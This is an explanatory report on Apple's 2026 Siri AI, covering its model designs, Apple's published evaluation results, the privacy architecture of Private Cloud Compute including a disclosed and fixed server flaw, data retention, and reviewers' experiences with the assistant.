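| Multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

The dense 3-billion model even had the advantage of training on nearly twice as much text. The planning result is encouraging for an assistant that has to choose app actions, but it may be partly luck, because the 12-billion version scored only 37.5. The method helped least with open-ended requests, the kind most like a conversation with a chatbot, where it closed about a third of the gap between the small and large models.

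The paper also helps explain why a device can keep the same experts for a while. The small model selected many of the same parameters for prompts from related fields, such as maths and physics. In the main model's first layer, it selected nearly the same parameters for all prompts. When the researchers wrote one instruction for a whole task and used the resulting selection for every question, scores mostly changed by less than a point.

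The pruned 9-billion-parameter model began its answer after 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.85 for the full model. The 0.47 seconds included 0.11 seconds to choose and load the parameters. Hou and colleagues ran these tests on graphics chips rather than phones, so the results don't show how long an iPhone takes to fetch experts from flash storage.

Apple also changed the method for its product. In the paper, the software selected each column separately and kept the same selection for the whole answer. Core Advanced selects from larger groups, always uses some of them, and updates its selection as it writes. The paper's models used 25–50% of their parameters, whereas Core Advanced uses 5–20%. The paper's scores show that the idea works, but they don't measure how good Core Advanced is.

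### How the server model divides its work

Apple's servers have more memory than a phone, so they can keep all of a model's experts ready. But a large model runs slowly on one chip, and several chips that share the work lose time waiting for one another.

Like nearly all large language models, Apple's are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. Engineers usually run a transformer on several chips by splitting the calculations within each layer. The chips must then combine their results twice per layer before any can continue, so with a 48-layer model they pause 96 times for each token generated.

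The server model that Apple introduced in 2025 uses a design called Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts. It consists of several narrower transformers, called tracks, that run side by side. Each track works through a few layers alone, then the tracks combine their results into a shared input for the next few layers. If they do this every four layers, a 48-layer model pauses to combine results 12 times, instead of 96 times if it paused twice per layer.

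Sharing results between tracks less often saves more time but leaves each track with less information from the others. *Parallel Track Transformers* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on models with eight tracks and no experts. When the tracks shared results every eight layers, the MMLU score fell from 56 to 36 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, but only from 63 to 61.5 per cent for one with 30 billion. The design therefore seems to suit large models better, though the 30-billion model also lost a few points on school-level maths problems.

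The speed gains were useful but much smaller than the drop in the number of stops. The 30-billion-parameter model began its answers 15 to 30 per cent sooner and then took 2 to 12 per cent less time per token. When serving many requests at once, the system produced at best almost 32 per cent more text per second, but in some tests with long answers it produced less than the ordinary design. Wang and colleagues used Nvidia chips, so the results may differ on Apple's.

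Each track has its own mixture of experts. Every token goes through all the tracks, but in every second layer, a router sends it to only some of each track's experts. The router never has to send a token from one track to another. This model can choose experts for each token, which would be too demanding for Core Advanced.

The phone's method would also be awkward on a server. Hou and colleagues noted that servers process many people's requests in one batch, and parameters chosen for one person's maths question may not suit another person's email. They suggested grouping similar requests.

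Apple's 2025 design also saves memory on long texts, which should help with long conversations. Three of every four layers use only the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the fourth can use all the preceding text.

Apple says AFM 3 Cloud keeps the parallel-track foundation with "several key upgrades" that make training more stable and help the model find and reason about information in long inputs. Apple hasn't said what the upgrades are, so details from 2025, such as the 4,096-token window, may no longer apply. It has said even less about Cloud Pro's design, only that it optimized the model for Nvidia's chips.

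### Training and compression

All five models share a common foundation. Apple trained them on public information, material it had licensed or bought, open-source data, data from its own studies, and synthetic data generated by software. Apple says it doesn't use customers' personal data or their interactions with its products, and that website owners can opt out.

The first and largest stage, pre-training, teaches a model to predict text. Apple ran this stage on Google's TPU chips and says it did much more pre-training than before, but doesn't say how much. For comparison, it trained the 2025 server model on 13.4 trillion tokens with 8,192 of these chips. Apple then developed the new models separately, adding abilities such as understanding audio and images, handling long inputs or generating pictures.

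Apple next trained the models on examples of good answers, then used several rounds of reinforcement learning. It has not described how it taught the new models to use apps, but its 2025 method suggests how it may have done so. A person gave a model a task in a test environment with working software tools and realistic data. If the model made a mistake, the person could go back to that step, correct it and let the model continue. The finished example recorded both the successful steps and the abandoned ones.

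Finally, Apple compressed the models. A 2-bit parameter can have only four values, which in the 2025 on-device model were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a learned scale. Apple rounded the parameters during training, so that the rest of the model learned to compensate for the errors. If it had rounded them all at the end, the errors would have added up.

Compression still lowered the 2025 on-device model's MMLU score from 67.8 to 64.4, even after Apple added a small set of parameters to recover some of the lost accuracy. The server model lost less than a point, but Apple compressed it less, to about 3.6 bits. Apple says it kept accuracy high in the 2026 models, but does not give the number of bits or the scores before and after compression.

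### How much better are the new models?

Apple's own graders judged how well the models' answers followed instructions, whether they were true and how they were presented. For most of the published results, the graders compared answers from a new model and its 2025 predecessor. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Apple's figures. Apple's 2025 charts included ties, so the graders are assumed to have had no preference in the remaining cases.

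| New model and task | Preferred the new one | Preferred the old one | No preference | New model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| Core, understanding images | Not published | Not published | Not published | More than 61% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

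The server model improved much more than Core. Graders preferred the old on-device model's answer to Core's on nearly one in four text prompts. For Core's image results, Apple published only the share that excludes ties, which makes the result look stronger when compared with the others. If ties were as common as for Cloud, graders preferred the new Core on about 29 per cent of all image prompts and the old model on about 18 per cent.

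Graders also rated the new voices on a five-point scale, giving Core Advanced 4.15 and Apple's existing system 3.87. The gap was wider for casual language, such as a text message read aloud (4.24 to 3.82). Apple says people can easily notice a difference of 0.1.

In other tests, the graders scored each answer on its own. Overall satisfaction with Cloud was about 36 per cent higher than with the 2025 server model, and Cloud followed instructions 21 per cent better. Cloud Pro's satisfaction score was higher than Cloud's by roughly 10 per cent for text and 14 per cent for images. Cloud Pro also did 14 per cent better in maths.

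These are relative gains, and Apple didn't publish the scores behind them. A 10 per cent gain could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88. If satisfaction is a percentage and Apple used comparable prompts throughout, Cloud Pro scored about 1.5 times as high as the 2025 server model. In that case, the older model can't have scored much above 67, since the maximum is 100, and some of the gain reflects its room for improvement.

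Graders also often disagree. When Apple collected preferences to train its 2025 models, people differed on about 20 to 30 per cent of the examples. Such disagreement matters less with many prompts, but Apple hasn't said how many prompts or graders it used in 2026. Cloud's lead over its predecessor is too wide to be mostly chance in any reasonably large test. Smaller differences, such as Cloud Pro's gain on text, are harder to judge.

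### What Apple left out

The biggest omission is a comparison with other companies' models. Apple published such comparisons in 2025, when its server model scored 80.2 on MMLU and OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, scored 85.7. Apple's graders also preferred GPT-4o's answers overall. Cloud is a great improvement on that server model, but this doesn't show whether it has caught up with rivals, which have also improved since. Amar Subramanya's claim that Cloud Pro is comparable to Google's best models came without published scores.

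In the 2025 results, Apple's server model scored almost five points lower on MMLU than Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model of similar size, yet Apple's graders favoured Apple's model. It helps to have more than one kind of test because people may prefer an answer that is clearer or better presented, even when the other model does better on tests of knowledge.

Apple also published no results for much of what makes Siri AI different from an ordinary chatbot. It names "agentic tool use" as one of Cloud Pro's main purposes, but gives no score for it. Its figures don't measure how often a model finds the right message or fills in a calendar event correctly.

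Apple promised more evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". It published its equivalent 2025 report on 17 July, about five weeks after WWDC (Apple, 2025), but does not appear to have published the 2026 report by early December. Apple described its June results as a snapshot of models still in development, so the versions it released in September may be better.

Simon's tests are among the few done outside Apple. On 20 maths problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the best open model tested, but it was the least accurate of the four models. The test was small, with only 20 problems run on one computer, and Apple advises developers in its guide not to use the on-device model for basic maths, programming or logical reasoning. Still, the result suggests that a model with 20 billion parameters won't necessarily do everything better than a smaller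 one.

Other researchers could compare Apple's models with a competitor's by asking both the same questions, because Apple's *Foundation Models framework* gives developers direct access to its models on the device and on its servers. This would test only the models, while a Siri answer also depends on whether the orchestrator picked the right model and gave it the right information.

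## Who can see what people ask Siri?

Apple says that when Siri AI uses a server, only the user can read the request, and staff at Apple and Google cannot. That promise covers the AI models, but not web searches, which Apple stores by default, or anything a user sends to ChatGPT.

In June 2026, Craig Federighi left out this distinction when he told journalists that people's requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone". Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, has the full quotation.

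### From the phone to the server and back

A phone may handle a Siri request itself or send it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, an Apple notice dated 26 October 2026, says that PCC also analyses requests to decide whether the answer should come from the device, its apps or the web. So a question may go to a server even if the answer is on the phone. People who don't turn on Siri AI keep an older Siri that doesn't use PCC.

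Apple's iMessage service uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message. An AI server can't work that way, because the model has to read the question to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's account of the original 2024 design, describes a system that treats a few individual servers as the recipients:

1. The phone combines the question with any personal data the model needs and specifies which model to use.
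2. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers the phone a small group of them. It can see which model the request needs, but not who is asking.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and software and rejects any that fail.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers in the group can decrypt it.
5. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
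6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple also has to keep out fake requests without learning who sent the real ones. Each request carries a single-use credential based on a blind signature, which lets Apple sign a number without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone picks a random number m and disguises it by multiplying it by rᵉ, where r is another random number and e is a public number. Apple signs the result by raising it to a secret power d. Because e and d cancel out, this gives mᵈ × r, and the phone divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number.) When the phone later sends the credential with a request, Apple can confirm that it signed m but can't tell which phone it signed m for.

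### The five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC in 2024 and says they also apply in Google's data centres. The last column describes Apple's own servers.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | The server deletes the data after answering, and a restart makes anything left in storage unreadable |
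| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not just company policy | Equipment outside the protected servers has no keys to decrypt requests |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way in, even during an outage | The servers have no remote login or debugging tools |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can go after one person's data without attacking the whole system | Requests don't identify the sender, and few servers can decrypt each one |
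| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | Apple publishes the software, and phones reject servers running anything else |

The second and third requirements deal with a common weakness of cloud services. A company may sincerely promise not to record what people ask, but an engineer who turns on extra logging to fix a fault could still record thousands of requests. PCC has no general logging system, and only measurements and log entries that Apple has approved in advance can leave a server.

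Non-targetability limits the damage if an attacker gets into a server. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for 20 of them (both figures are invented). An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most about 2 per cent of requests, and couldn't choose whose. To pick out one person by internet address, the attacker would also need to control the relay and the load balancer.

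### How a phone checks a server

Attestation is how a server proves which software it is running. The server's hardware calculates a fingerprint for each piece of software, a number that changes if anyone alters the code. A security chip signs the fingerprints with a key that nobody can copy from the chip. The phone checks the signature and looks for the same fingerprints in a public log. If they aren't there, the phone doesn't encrypt its request in a form the server can read.

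If a dishonest employee installed software that copied every request, the fingerprints would change and phones would reject the server. Apple itself could still approve such software and add it to the log. But it couldn't remove the entry without being detected, and it has promised to publish the software for every entry.

Apple allows itself up to 90 days to make the software available to outside researchers, or less if the relevant software update comes out sooner. Researchers may therefore be inspecting software that has already handled requests for weeks. Attestation can identify the software but can't show that it has no mistakes.

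### What changed in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, where AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs. Some of Apple's own servers were already in buildings that other companies operate, according to the system description in its latest audit report. The bigger change was in the hardware, since Apple designed the earlier servers around its own chips, while the new ones use processors from Intel, graphics chips (GPUs) from Nvidia and a security chip from Google.

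A cloud company normally runs a customer's software in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with the company's host software. Whoever controls the host can usually read the virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that encrypt and isolate that memory while the software runs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains Google's part in the system, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes what Apple added. The weaknesses in the last column follow from how each protection works.

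| Protection | What it defends against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Host software or Google administrators reading the virtual machine's memory | Indirect clues, such as timing, and flaws in Intel's chips |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | Someone reading data on the GPUs or on its way to them | Flaws in Nvidia's chips or their software |
| Google's Titan chip | Altered software or hardware when the server starts | Attacks on a server that started correctly |
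| Append-only hardware ledger | Someone adding or swapping a machine without leaving a record | Tampering with a machine already on the list |
| Two independent roots of trust | One company's compromised chip or key vouching for a fake server | A failure of both roots, or a mistake in Apple's own software |

A root of trust is the chip or key that all later checks depend on. If it gives false evidence, those checks can't be trusted. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots made by different companies, so an attacker who stole one company's key still couldn't pass off a fake server as real.

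Researchers have found ways around confidential computing in general. In a side-channel attack, someone who controls the host infers secret data from how long operations take or which parts of memory they use. Someone with physical access to a server can also tap the connection between its processor and memory. These attacks take skill, but a company that runs data centres has the access and expertise.

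NVIDIA says its technology means that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at people's data. But Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, argued in a June talk that confidential computing is not enough by itself, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Krstić ranked cloud AI systems on a four-level scale and said systems at the highest level must also resist side-channel attacks and tampering with hardware before it is installed. Apple, which wrote the scale, puts PCC at that level.

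To counter these attacks, Apple checks the host as well as the virtual machine. Apple and Google built host software whose source code anyone can inspect, and attestation covers everything from the hardware's built-in software to the program that runs the model. Apple also keeps the decryption keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside data, and frequently restarts the software that handles requests. These steps make an attack through the host much harder, but they do less against someone who can tamper with the hardware, which is why the ledger and the second root of trust matter.

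### Were the protections complete at release?

Apple said on 8 June that the Google servers would move gradually towards "the complete set of protections" over the summer. So people who tested Siri AI during that time may have sent requests to servers that didn't yet have all of those protections.

It's unclear whether Apple had finished the technical work by 14 September, when it released Siri AI. In a privacy notice dated the same day, Apple promises that PCC doesn't store people's data or let Apple see it. The promise applies equally to Apple's servers and Google's, but it doesn't show how much of the work was done.

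Apple also promised to let researchers check the Google system by publishing all the software, providing research tools and giving some researchers access to working servers in a special research mode. It said it would publish an updated security guide and details of the research programme "later this year". It isn't clear how much of this Apple has provided.

In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* released similar material for PCC on Apple's own chips. The material included a detailed guide and software that simulates a PCC server on a Mac, and Apple offered rewards to anyone who found a flaw.

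*Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) concluded in June that until Apple allowed the same inspection of the Google system, people would largely have to take Apple's word that it was secure. That is a fair standard even if the design is excellent, because the main advantage of PCC over an ordinary cloud service is that outsiders can test the claims.

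### What outsiders have found

At least one researcher has used Apple's tools to find a serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), published by the security company Sentry, describes how Drinor, who works with the company, examined the program that sets up a PCC server when it starts. The program downloads software packages and unpacks them with full control over the machine.

The names of the files inside a package weren't checked. In a file name, two dots mean "the folder above", so a name with enough of them could put the file almost anywhere on the server. Apple's published source code had a function for checking the packages' settings, but it was empty. A separate fingerprint check was optional, so an attacker who supplied the settings could leave it out. Drinor used the flaw to send a server's operating data to an outside machine.

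Apple paid a reward of $150,000. Sentry says the flaw compromised PCC's privacy guarantees. Apple makes a narrower claim in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, where it says an attacker in "a privileged network position" might be able to leak sensitive information. Apple had fixed the problem by 18 May, more than two months before Sentry published its account.

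The case supports both Apple and its critics. Attestation confirms that a server runs Apple's approved software, and here the approved software contained the mistake. But Drinor could find it because Apple had published the software and a way to test it, which most cloud companies don't do.

Apple also pays for an outside audit, but it covers only the controls over setting up PCC servers. In June 2026 the auditor concluded that these controls had been effective from May 2025 to April 2026. They are meant to ensure that each server contains genuine, unaltered Apple hardware. People from three separate Apple teams have to take part before a server gets its certificate, and the server must pass five checks.

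The auditor did not assess Apple's devices, the quality of its AI, requests to ChatGPT or physical security at the data centres that other companies run for Apple. The audit period ended before Apple announced the Google extension, so the findings don't apply to Google's servers. Apple wrote the description of the system. The auditor says its report is only for Apple, its business customers and members of one of its security research programmes.

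Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but welcomed Apple's openness because it lets others check the company's claims. Apple's system reduces the need for expertise in one way, because the phone checks every server automatically, but the user still has to trust that somebody competent has looked at the software the phone accepts.

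In a post quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, Jonathan Sandhu, who designs defence and business computer systems, asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. Sandhu also thought that Apple had designed the new system because it depended on Google's AI, not because it was good for privacy. That may be true, but Apple's motive doesn't show whether the protections work.

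Apple does not appear to have answered Sandhu directly, but the design is a partial answer. If it works as Apple describes, Google has no stored requests to hand over and no keys to decrypt new ones. Google also can't replace the software on its own, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. A government could try to make Apple approve a different version, but the public log would record it. The remaining risk is an order requiring Google to help with a physical attack on its own servers. Apple could not challenge that order in court and might not detect the attack.

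### What Apple keeps

Siri requests can go to places other than PCC. In the Lotus House example, the server deletes the question after answering, but Siri may have searched the web for the restaurant's policy. Apple stores search queries, including those made through Siri, and uses them to improve its products. Users can stop this by turning off "Help Apple Improve Search" in the Search settings.

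Apple's notices list several other kinds of data.

| Data | Does Apple keep it? | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a request to PCC | No | Until the server has answered |
| Web search queries | Yes, unless the user turns this off | No limit given in the Siri notice |
| Type of request, whether it worked, device details and approximate location (if allowed) | Yes | Up to two years |
| Size of a PCC request, features used and time taken | It may | No limit given |
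| Recordings and transcripts | Only if the user agrees | Up to two years, or longer if someone reviews them |
| Conversations in the Siri app | On iCloud, in a form Apple can't read | The user decides |

The phone may also send Apple the names of the user's contacts and how they are related, labels for people in photos, and a list of installed apps. Apple uses these to help Siri recognize names and to judge whether it understood a request. Apple says it doesn't sell any of this or use it to build marketing profiles.

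Apple attaches a random identifier to Siri data instead of linking it to the user's account. The identifier for the request history changes several times an hour. This makes it hard to assemble a record of everything one person has asked. It offers less protection when a single query identifies the person, for example by combining a full name with a street or an illness.

Users who agree to help improve Siri let Apple see much more. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* says the company may then store everything they say or type to Siri, along with the replies. Reviewers look at a small share of this and may see related details, such as contacts' names. Only Apple employees can listen to the recordings, but Apple doesn't make the same promise about transcripts. The stored data can include conversations from the Siri app. End-to-end encryption on iCloud doesn't prevent this, because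 users have agreed to give Apple a separate copy.

People can see some of what leaves their device. If they turn on the Apple Intelligence Report in the privacy settings, they can export a record of requests sent to PCC or ChatGPT.

### Conversation history and memory

Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* found that a test version of the Siri app kept conversations forever by default. Users could set Siri to delete them after 30 days or a year instead, under "Keep Conversations" in the Siri settings.

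The writer called the history a "permanent digital diary" and worried about a detailed record of people's habits being stored in the cloud. Apple's encryption protects well against that risk because only the user's own devices can decrypt the synced conversations, but it doesn't stop a partner or thief who can unlock the phone from reading them. A shorter history protects against both risks, but it also removes the old answers that people wanted the app for.

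Apple has said much less about what Siri remembers from one conversation to the next. Bloomberg reported in January that the company was considering sharp limits on that memory. The October notice says only that a history of Siri and Dictation use stays on the device and may be used to personalize Siri. Turning off both Siri and Dictation deletes that history.

Siri may need this kind of memory less than other chatbots do. ChatGPT has to remember that a user's sister is vegetarian, whereas Siri can look for the message in which she said so. Users can stop Siri from looking through an app's content by adding the app to a list of excluded apps.

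### ChatGPT and Google Search

The ChatGPT extension is off until the user turns it on. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a December 2025 notice that predates Siri AI, says Siri asks before sending a request to ChatGPT unless the user has named ChatGPT or turned off the confirmation. OpenAI receives the request and any attached files, along with details such as country, language and device type. Apple hides the user's IP address from OpenAI but shares an approximate location.

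What OpenAI may do with a request depends on whether the user has signed in to a ChatGPT account. If not, Apple's terms bar OpenAI from training its models on the request, and from keeping it unless the law requires it to. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* says the company doesn't store these requests or use them for training. If the user has signed in, their ChatGPT settings apply, and OpenAI may save the conversation and train its models on it. Subscribers get their paid features by signing in, so they have a reason to choose the less private option.

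In both cases users have only the two companies' word, since they can't check OpenAI's servers as they can check PCC.

Google also receives a picture directly when someone points the iPhone's camera at an object and taps the Google Search button. Google's own privacy policy applies to the picture, though Apple hides the user's IP address. This is separate from Apple's use of Google servers to run its model, where Google isn't supposed to see anything.

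Requests that Siri sends to another company may still reach Apple. In *AppleStorm*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Magid (2025) reported that requests to ChatGPT passed through Apple's servers and that Siri also sent copies of some of them to Apple's search service. Magid tested the older Siri, but under the October 2026 notice, Apple still records the type of each ChatGPT request made through Siri and whether it succeeded.

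## How well does the new Siri work?

Siri AI is much better than the old Siri, especially at finding things in a user's own messages, mail and photos. It is slower at some simple commands, and reviewers who use the leading chatbots heavily find its language models weaker. Most of the evidence comes from technology writers who tried Siri on their own devices.

### Pogue's 125 requests

David Pogue, a technology writer who had used the test version all summer, ran the biggest of these tests. In the week Apple released Siri AI, he made 125 requests to see how often it got things right. They ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?", according to *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026). For the first, Siri only has to find a single answer, but for the second it has to go through recent messages and work out which ones still need a reply.

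David Pogue tested the new Siri and called it "a phone changer". In *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, Snell (2026) describes the results as "some surprising successes and a few failures" and thinks the failures show that Apple needs to connect Siri to more apps.

Pogue's rough description suggests that the new Siri is an improvement on the version Apple abandoned. At the success rates Robby Walker gave Siri's staff in March 2025, 125 requests would have produced 25 to 42 failures, more than the "few" that Pogue reported. The comparison is loose because Walker was describing a particular set of features and Pogue chose his own requests.

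Pogue's second post is a log of 24 hours that included a dinner with friends and a flight from New York to Austin, Texas. He picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential. Siri gave him what he wanted on 12 of his first 14 requests. While he was wrapping up a power cord, it told him when his flight left. It also found his hotel membership number while other guests queued behind him at the front desk.

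Fourteen requests are too few to establish a success rate. If they were a random sample of what people ask, 12 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 57 to 98 per cent. The same share of successes in 125 requests would narrow the range to about 78 to 91 per cent. But neither of Pogue's sets of requests was random, and testing more requests doesn't correct for that.

### Finding personal information

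Reviewers were most impressed when Siri found something they had half forgotten. *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), a post on the podcaster Allison Sheridan's site, gives an example. The writer was recording a video about an app called Blip and wondered whether they had ever donated to its developers. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate.

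In *iOS 27 Review*, Moren (2026) describes asking Siri about a pool party his wife had mentioned in a text message. Siri gave him the date and the guests. One guest's name was ambiguous, but Siri identified the right person because a partner's name appeared nearby. This is very close to what Kelsey Peterson demonstrated in 2024.

Siri can also use information that nobody wrote down. When Pogue asked for the name of the barbecue restaurant he had visited on his last trip to Austin, Siri worked it out from his photos. It sometimes helps before anyone asks. When podfeet phoned a Las Vegas hotel to change a booking, the iPhone displayed the confirmation number from an email while the call was still ringing.

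Cult of Mac (2026) repeated Apple's keynote demonstrations in June with a reviewer's own data, and nearly all worked as well as they had for Apple.

Some searches fail in ways that users may not notice. Pogue asked for a photo of himself with Tim Cook, and Siri replied that it couldn't find one. The photo existed, but Pogue had never labelled Cook's face in his photo library. He got around this by asking for photos taken at Apple Park, the company's headquarters.

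Pogue tried again because he knew the photo was there. Podfeet didn't know whether the donation to Blip had happened, so if Siri had missed the email about it and said no, podfeet would have had little reason to doubt the answer. A wrong "no" can therefore do more harm than an obvious mistake, and it is less likely to appear in a review.

Siri's wrong answers can be hard to spot. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* asked a summer test version for the latest transaction in Messages and got a payment from earlier that day that wasn't the most recent. Siri found the right payment once the reviewer pointed out the mistake, but someone relying on Siri for the answer would have accepted the first one.

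Siri has had lasting trouble with health information. Business Insider (2026) found in June that Siri wouldn't answer questions about physical activity, saying it needed access to the Health app when it already had it. In September, after the release, Snell listed Health among the apps that Siri still needed to connect to better.

New users may also judge Siri too soon, before the phone has finished indexing their content. In *Siri AI Hands On*, a review of the June test version, indexing took a little over a week.

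### Simple commands and delays

Siri AI handles timers and alarms more flexibly than the old Siri. MacStories found that it could set several timers from one command. The Techlicious reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked which others were set for around that time. Siri listed two, at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the reviewer said to turn on "those" as well.

But the new Siri can be slow at things the old one did quickly. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls it very capable but complains that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. Podfeet had a worse delay when using Siri to open a garage door through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. After recognizing the command, Siri took another five to ten seconds to send the instruction.

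The design probably explains much of this, since even "pause" now goes through a language model. Podfeet's request also had further to travel because it was made on an Apple Watch, which relies on a nearby iPhone.

The new Siri may be worse than the old one for someone who mostly uses it to pause music and open the garage. The hybrid version that Apple abandoned would have kept the quicker method for commands like these.

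Heer's blog also has one of the few direct comparisons with the old Siri. In 2018, Heer tried a set of requests from an early demonstration of the assistant, and later repeated them on the first test version of Siri AI. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), the old Siri always stumbled over the last three words of "a romantic place for Italian food near my office", while the new one handled the request flawlessly. The extra seconds are worthwhile for this kind of request, which combines a restaurant search with a personal detail, the location of Heer's office.

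### Acting inside apps

While looking at a web page about an upcoming flight, Moren asked Siri to add the flight to his calendar, and it did. On a long drive, he asked for a podcast episode about the American Revolution without knowing its title. The episode was old, and he didn't subscribe to the podcast. Siri found the episode after a pause and played it when he said "Play that". Moren wrote that he would never have tried this with the old Siri.

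Both examples use Apple's own apps. *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* (Singh, 2026) compares Siri AI with Gemini in other companies' apps, based on everyday use in India with an iPhone and a Google Pixel phone. Singh keeps tasks in the app TickTick. Siri could list, add and change them without Singh naming the app each time, while Gemini put a new task in Google Tasks without asking. Siri could also add groceries to a basket in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app.

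Singh writes for Android Authority, a site about Google's phone software, and had expected Gemini to win easily, so the verdict does not come from an Apple enthusiast. But the verdict depends heavily on where a person lives, and someone in Chicago with different apps might reach the opposite conclusion. Gemini works with the grocery service Instacart and the property site Zillow in North America, but Singh uses neither. According to Singh, Apple's staff in India had worked closely with local developers to prepare their apps for Siri.

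Siri sometimes fails even with an app that it supports. Podfeet often asks Siri to send messages with the messaging app Telegram. This usually worked, but by late October Siri was sometimes replying, "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram." Podfeet wondered whether Siri had interpreted the word as an old-fashioned telegram. When the request fails, someone out walking has to stop and type the message.

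The new Siri also can't take over long tasks. Federico Viticci of MacStories spent his first weeks with Siri trying to use it in place of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and concluded this was the wrong approach. After three months, Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, still thought nothing else on the market worked as well with the iPhone's own apps.

### Questions and conversations

Siri handles short factual questions well. When Pogue's friends couldn't remember which three women in Greek mythology shared one eye, Siri correctly named the Graeae. *The New Siri AI*, a post on Benjamin Mayo's blog, says that even the summer test version was good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use, partly because it was quicker to open than the ChatGPT app.

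Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* describes a more demanding request, made in June. The reviewer asked Siri to take an electric Audi's efficiency results from a review and compare them with a Lucid model's. All the results were accurate. This is better evidence than most because the reviewer had tested both cars and could recognize a wrong figure.

The worst answer in Pogue's log was true but useless. He was hungry and had little time between two talks, so he asked Siri for the closest food of any kind. Siri sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building. It had located the machine correctly but didn't account for whether he could get in.

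Moren had a milder case of the same problem. On a walk, he asked how far away a skyscraper on the horizon was. Siri answered, but he realized it had plotted directions to the building.

In both cases Siri misjudged what the person needed. Moren also warns about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The reviewers describe few clear examples, but they may have missed others, because an invented detail about a film, unlike a locked door, can go unnoticed unless someone checks it.

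Reviewers disagree about how well Siri follows a conversation. Techlicious asked about a World Cup match and then about its red cards, and Siri recognized that the second question was about the same match. But the Tom's Guide reviewer found that Siri stumbled "a lot" over follow-up questions. Both used test versions that Apple was still changing, and neither describes a long conversation like those people have with ChatGPT.

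Viticci found Siri's models "subpar" and couldn't see them replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. RedShark News reported in June that one reviewer thought Siri was about six months behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Mayo and Viticci may both be right, since Mayo was writing about occasional trivia questions and Viticci uses AI agents for much of his work.

### Speech

Siri understood Moren when he asked for the podcast in a moving car. Pogue could correct a dictated message by saying, "Change 'except' to 'accept.'" The two words sound almost the same, so Siri had to use context to find the mistake.

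Business Insider's reviewer, who has a non-American accent, said the June version sometimes misunderstood requests that Gemini usually got right. Mayo thought Apple's dictation was still a bit behind, though the language model could usually infer what he meant. Recognition errors can therefore go unnoticed in a request to Siri, where the general meaning is enough, but they remain in the text of a dictated letter.

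Podfeet wanted to dictate ideas for an article during a walk, with pauses to think. Siri suggested Voice Control, an accessibility feature that lets people operate a device by speech, but couldn't turn it on. The note dictated with Voice Control was almost entirely nonsense. Siri recommended a poor tool for the job, but Voice Control is separate from Siri, so the garbled text isn't a fair measure of Siri's speech recognition.

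During a live show, podfeet read out an old sarcastic remark, "Gee thanks, Siri, great job." A HomePod mini in the room, which still runs the older Siri, replied that it was nice to be appreciated.

### Refusals and safeguards

Siri refuses some requests as unsafe. A reviewer for The Verge, in a hands-on reposted by techyes (2026), gave the June version a "shady prompt" and got a curt refusal. The reviewer also asked Siri and Gemini why the flowers outside the house were wilting. Gemini's answer began by saying how frustrating that must be, while Siri's went straight to the possible causes.

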